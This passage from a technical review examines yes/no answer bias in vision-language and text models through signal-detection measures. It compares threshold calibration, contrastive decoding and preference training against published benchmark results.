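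*Dr. No* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in VLMs that can decline to answer. Adding a larger constant to the score of the "can't answer" option made the models decline more of the unanswerable questions, but large constants also made them decline questions they could have answered. Constants of about 1 to 4 gave the best balance.

### Setting the threshold

The most direct way to set t is to use questions with known answers. *RBCorr*, which covers text models, averages the log-probability of each answer word over a balanced set of such questions, then subtracts each average from that word's score on new questions. For yes/no questions, this sets t to the average log-odds. Because the set is balanced, that average lies halfway between the centres of the two bell curves, so c becomes 0. About 100 questions gave a stable correction, and larger sets added little.

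Without known answers, a researcher can average the evidence over whatever questions arrive, a method called batch calibration. It can fail badly if the questions are unbalanced. If four out of five proposed flag names are right, the average evidence is 0.3 × d' above the midpoint, so c becomes +0.42 and Model A is right 66% of the time, down from 84% without correction. Batch calibration raises the threshold in this case, even though a lower one is best when most names are right.

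Another method that needs no known answers is to ask the question about an input with no content, such as "N/A" for text or a plain grey image for a VLM, on the assumption that any remaining leaning is the model's own. But the correct answer to "Is this the flag of Chad?" is "no" when the image is plain grey, so even a model with no leaning should have negative log-odds. Using that value as t would push its answers about real flags towards "yes".

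*RBCorr* compares the three methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over four sets of yes/no questions, the base model's accuracy rose by 14.0 points with correction using known answers, 13.3 with batch calibration and 9.3 with content-free inputs. The instruction-tuned version gained only about 2 points from each. The base model improved most on reading-comprehension questions, where it had given the same answer 91% of the time. Its accuracy on them rose from 59% to 88%, so the bias had obscured much of its ability.

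The corrections rarely worked outside the setting they were made for. *RBCorr* counts a transfer as successful if it keeps at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers to another set of questions met that standard, and 10% of transfers to another prompt format or to another model in the same family. VLMs may well have the same problem. LLaVA-1.5 7B was biased towards "yes" on Winoground's captions (c = −1.82) but towards "no" on MME (c = +0.28), so a threshold that corrected its bias on Winoground would make it reject even more correct names of landmarks and actors on MME.

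### Calibrated thresholds and calibrated confidence

"Calibration" usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% on many questions, the proposed name should be right in 80% of them. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) computes that probability from the scores of the two answer words alone, which amounts to converting the log-odds into a percentage.

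A model can have one kind of calibration without the other. Dividing all log-odds by 2 turns a confidence of 95% into 81% but changes no answers, because every value stays on the same side of zero. Moving t can change answers without changing the probabilities. A model may have well-calibrated confidence on the questions people usually ask, where most names are right, and still lean towards "yes" on a balanced test.

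### Why 83% is a ceiling

Wu and Latecki tried several corrections on VLMs. Every average in the table covers the same eight models and comes from one benchmark of 957 yes/no questions about whether things in a photograph match, mostly in colour or material. None of the questions concerns a named entity.

| Correction | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.4% |
| Contrast with a grey image, best setting | 72.1% |
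| Average answer for grey images subtracted | 70.3% |
| Visual contrastive decoding, best setting | 71.8% |
| One threshold, fitted on separate questions | 72.1% |
| Several thresholds, fitted on separate questions | 68.5% |
| One threshold, fitted on the test answers | 74.4% |
| Several thresholds, fitted on the test answers | 83.0% |

"Several thresholds" means a different one for each model, each property (colour or material) and each wording ("same" or "different"). The 83.0% is the upper limit for thresholds of this kind, because Wu and Latecki chose them using the answers to the test questions, which nobody has in actual use. With thresholds chosen on separate questions, accuracy was four points lower than with no correction.

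Even as a ceiling, 83.0% makes the correction look better than it is, because most of the pairs differ and a model that always answered "different" would score 76.8%. The fitted thresholds brought the models close to doing that. They were right about 97.6% of the differing pairs but only 31.1% of the matching ones, and the average of those two figures, 64.3%, is slightly below the 65.1% the models reached without correction. A single threshold can't favour "different" in this way, because "different" means "yes" in one wording and "no" in the other. This probably explains why it gained only two points.

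Thresholds fitted on separate questions gave 67.4% on matching pairs and 64.1% on differing pairs. A more even split between the two kinds of pair in those questions would probably give about this result, but an unstable bias could too. Describing each object first and then deciding without the image reached 83.2% with no fitted threshold, and improved results on both kinds of pair.

### Visual contrastive decoding

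Visual contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once on the real image and once on a copy with added noise. It then combines the two scores for each possible next word:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the real image − α × score with the noisy image

The strength α is often set to 1. The method assumes that when noise hides most of the image, the model relies on general associations, such as a mouse beside a keyboard. Subtracting the scores for the noisy image should remove the effect of those associations and leave the part that depends on the original image.

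On a yes/no question, the method works out as a threshold that varies from question to question. If m is the log-odds with the real image and n the log-odds with the noisy one, the new answer is "yes" when

m > n × α / (1 + α)

With α at 1, the threshold is half of n, the log-odds of "yes" for the noisy picture. If a model is shown Mali's flag and asked whether it is Chad's, its log-odds might be −0.5 for the clear picture and −3 for the noisy one. The threshold is then −1.5, and because −0.5 is above it, the model's correct "no" changes to "yes".

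Yin and colleagues found that adding noise to the image does make a model answer "no" more often. On POPE's random COCO questions, it lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's yes-rate from 39% to 28%, apparently because the model could no longer detect the objects. Subtracting the noisy-image scores therefore pushed the final answers towards "yes". The table shows the result where the model had leaned towards "no" (COCO, random) and where it had leaned towards "yes" (GQA, adversarial), with d' and c calculated from the accuracies and yes-rates.

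| Method | POPE questions | Accuracy | Yes-rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | COCO, random | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | COCO, random | 88.6% | 46.4% | 2.46 | +0.19 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | COCO, random | 87.6% | 40.2% | 2.71 | +0.59 |
| Near-ties changed to "yes" | COCO, random | 89.6% | 44.2% | 2.67 | +0.35 |
| None | GQA, adversarial | 80.9% | 53.9% | 1.77 | −0.14 |
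| Visual contrastive decoding | GQA, adversarial | 78.0% | 63.3% | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | GQA, adversarial | 80.5% | 55.9% | 1.76 | −0.22 |
| Near-ties changed to "yes" | GQA, adversarial | 76.4% | 65.9% | 1.69 | −0.58 |

Contrastive decoding raised accuracy by 1.5 points in the first case and lowered it by 2.9 in the second, and d' didn't rise in either. The two controls can't improve a model's perception of the image, since one only adds a sentence to the prompt and the other answers "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. Yet the second control beat contrastive decoding on the COCO questions. For the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B, the added sentence alone raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for contrastive decoding.

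On MME, contrastive decoding lowered the smaller model's perception score from 1,475 to 1,390. The perception section includes the questions about actors, landmarks, film posters and artworks, but the total doesn't show whether contrastive decoding affected scores on those questions more or less than on the others.

Another part of the apparent gain comes from a rule usually used with contrastive decoding, which discards any word whose probability is less than a set fraction, often a tenth, of the most likely word's. Yin and colleagues give an example in which the wrong answer, "yes", has a probability of 8.8% and "no" has 91.2%. A model that draws its answer at random would sometimes say "yes", but the rule discards that option, so the answer is always "no". On adversarial GQA questions, contrastive decoding raised the accuracy of randomly drawn answers from 75.1% to 76.4%, and the rule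 alone raised it to 76.3%. Comparing contrastive decoding with randomly drawn answers therefore overstates its benefit, and the fair baseline is the model's most probable answer.

### Looking at each layer

The yes-rates show that contrastive decoding moves the threshold, but it might also lower the log-odds of false "yes" answers relative to true ones. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5 7B with 9,000 POPE questions. They applied the model's final output step to the internal state at every layer, which gives the log-odds the model would have if it stopped at that layer.

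A simple classifier could detect from the eighth of 32 layers whether the object was present. By layer 12, another could predict whether the model was about to give a false "yes". The model therefore contains the information needed for a selective correction, but contrastive decoding barely used it. It raised the final log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.32 when that answer was false and 3.60 when it was true. Of the false answers, 96.5% moved further towards "yes".

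The push towards "yes" was nearly equal for true and false answers. Had it been much larger for true answers, it would have been harmless, because a higher threshold could then have separated the two groups. In a random pair of one false and one true "yes", the false one received the smaller push only 52% of the time. To check that their test could detect a useful correction, Bendre and colleagues tried an artificial shift based on the classifier, which scored 88% on the same measure.

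Bendre and colleagues then replaced contrastive decoding with a constant push for every question. The model was right 85.5% of the time without correction and 85.0% with contrastive decoding. Giving every question the method's average push of 1.23 raised accuracy to 86.5%, so varying the push between questions lowered accuracy. The best constant, 0.84, reached 86.9%. They used the correct answers to find that constant, but not to calculate the average push.

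Some of these gains may not be real improvements. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected POPE's labels, 42% to 44% of the correct answers were "yes", and the uncorrected model already answered "yes" 41% of the time. Part of the gain from pushing it towards "yes" may therefore come from agreeing with wrong labels. The layer-by-layer results also cover only one model and one benchmark.

### A partial defence

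"Contrastive decoding" covers several methods that weaken the second run in different ways and don't all have the same effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, compared four of them on yes/no questions about objects. Of these, instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction in the second run, self-introspective decoding keeps only the least useful parts of the image, and AvisC alters how the model represents the image. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

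| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 2.05 | +0.37 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 1.99 | +0.27 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% | 2.08 | +0.43 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 2.13 | +0.28 |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 2.18 | +0.38 |

AvisC raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, which no constant can do. Its c hardly changed, so its small gain in accuracy comes from better discrimination. Chen and colleagues attribute the slightly higher accuracy of self-introspective decoding to a stronger leaning towards "yes". That seems to be only part of the explanation. If c had changed as it did but d' had stayed at 2.05, accuracy would have been about 83.8% instead of 84.7%. But the rise in d' may not be dependable, since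 the same method lowered d' from 2.30 to 2.23 in tests by Bendre and colleagues.

*CONCOR* also introduces a measure that yes-bias can't affect. The measure uses five candidate objects for each of 2,000 photographs and checks whether the contrast raises the scores of present objects more than those of absent ones. Some methods consistently favoured the present objects, while others made large changes that were often wrong. Increasing α helped some methods and harmed others. So the case against visual contrastive decoding is strong, but it doesn't automatically extend to every method that compares two runs. The objects are again everyday ones, and a method that helps a model notice a chair may not help one that has never learned what Mukden Palace looks like.

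### Training with matched wrong answers

Training can change both the threshold and what the model recognises. For VaPR, Wadhawan and colleagues built 30,000 pairs of answers to questions about images. They used GPT-4o to edit each correct answer into a wrong one of similar length and style, such as "six planes" in place of "four planes". They split the yes-or-no questions evenly between the two answers to offset the surplus of "yes" in the original data.

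They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to raise the log-probability of the correct answer relative to that of the wrong one. If wrong answers tend to be longer or worded differently, a model can learn to spot them without looking at the image, which the matched pairs make harder.

This training weakened the models' bias towards "yes" on NaturalBench and began to turn it into a bias towards "no". This new bias was largest in LLaVA-1.5 13B, although the training data had equal numbers of both answers. The table compares the models' NaturalBench scores after this training with their scores after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without the comparison to wrong answers.

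| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 12.7 | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 14.9 | 13.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 30.8 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.0 | 23.8 | 32.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data made all four models worse, so the balance of "yes" and "no" answers can't have produced the gains. Wadhawan and colleagues suspect the models overfitted to a fairly small dataset.

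The higher scores also do not prove that preference training improved the models' discrimination. The scores appear to be group accuracy, which requires two correct "yes" answers and two correct "no" answers. If the four answers are independent, the chance of getting all four right is H² × (1 − F)². The invented Model A would score 14% and Model B 33%, although their d' is the same. A better threshold alone could therefore produce larger gains than those in the table. Hit rates and false-alarm rates from before and after training would show how much of the improvement comes from better discrimination.

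Dong and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and criterion, but in text models that had to decide whether to use a tool. They first steered a model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal states, which shifted its leaning, and then trained the model to imitate its steered copy. In four models, this moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose if a model had been too reluctant to act and fell if it had been too ready to act. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion.

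The same distinction matters for VLMs that confirm names. A model can learn to say "no" more often without learning anything new about flags, but it needs new knowledge to tell Chad's flag from Romania's. A training set meant to correct the bias can also have the opposite effect, as Chodavarapu's did with LLaVA-1.5 7B.

### A test for any remedy

Any proposed remedy should be reported with hit and false-alarm rates from before and after. If only the criterion c changes, the remedy is equivalent to moving the decision threshold, whatever its mechanism. Redistributing attention in LLaVA-1.5 7B, for example, mostly shifted c. That may still be useful, but adjusting the threshold directly could have the same effect without a second run or retraining.

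A small change in d' is harder to interpret, because moving the threshold can slightly change the calculated d' if the two bell curves differ in width. A safer comparison, used by Bendre and colleagues, replaces the remedy with a constant. The constant should give the same yes-rate as the remedy, and the remedy counts as an improvement in recognition only if it is more accurate than the constant.

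The two kinds of remedy also have different effects when the mix of right and wrong names changes. The table compares the invented Model A with two altered versions, one with its criterion moved to 0 and the other with the same criterion of −0.95 but a d' of 2.

| Invented model | 80% of names right | 50% right | 20% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 68% | 51% |
| Model A with c moved to 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
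| Model A with d' raised to 2 | 88% | 75% | 61% |

The two remedies do equally well on the balanced test, but moving the threshold lowers the score by eight points when most names are right, while raising d' improves it in all three cases. For a remedy with a fixed threshold, a researcher can calculate these figures from H and F. Batch calibration requires a new test for each mix of right and wrong names, because the mix changes the threshold.

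The wrong names should include look-alikes as well as random ones. A remedy tuned on flags as different as Chad's and Japan's could score well and still accept "Romania" for Chad's flag every time. Testing the same names as a forced choice also helps, because a constant bias towards "yes" cancels out. If a remedy improves the yes/no answers but leaves the forced choices unchanged, it has probably only moved the threshold for answering "yes".

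Another check is whether a remedy has changed the model's judgment or only its preference for an answer word. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a "yes" combines a verdict, an answer word and often a position, since prompts usually list "yes" first. These can be separated by reversing the question and, independently, the order of the options. If a remedy leads a model to answer "no" to both a question and its reversal, it has only replaced a bias toward "yes" with a bias toward "no".

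Such a test needs many questions. With 100 right and 100 wrong names, Model B's d' of 1.38 has a standard error of about 0.19, which is larger than the gain from AvisC. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 1,500 names of each kind. Asking the same questions before and after the remedy makes the comparison more precise, but a few dozen flags would still be too few to distinguish a modest improvement in recognition from chance.
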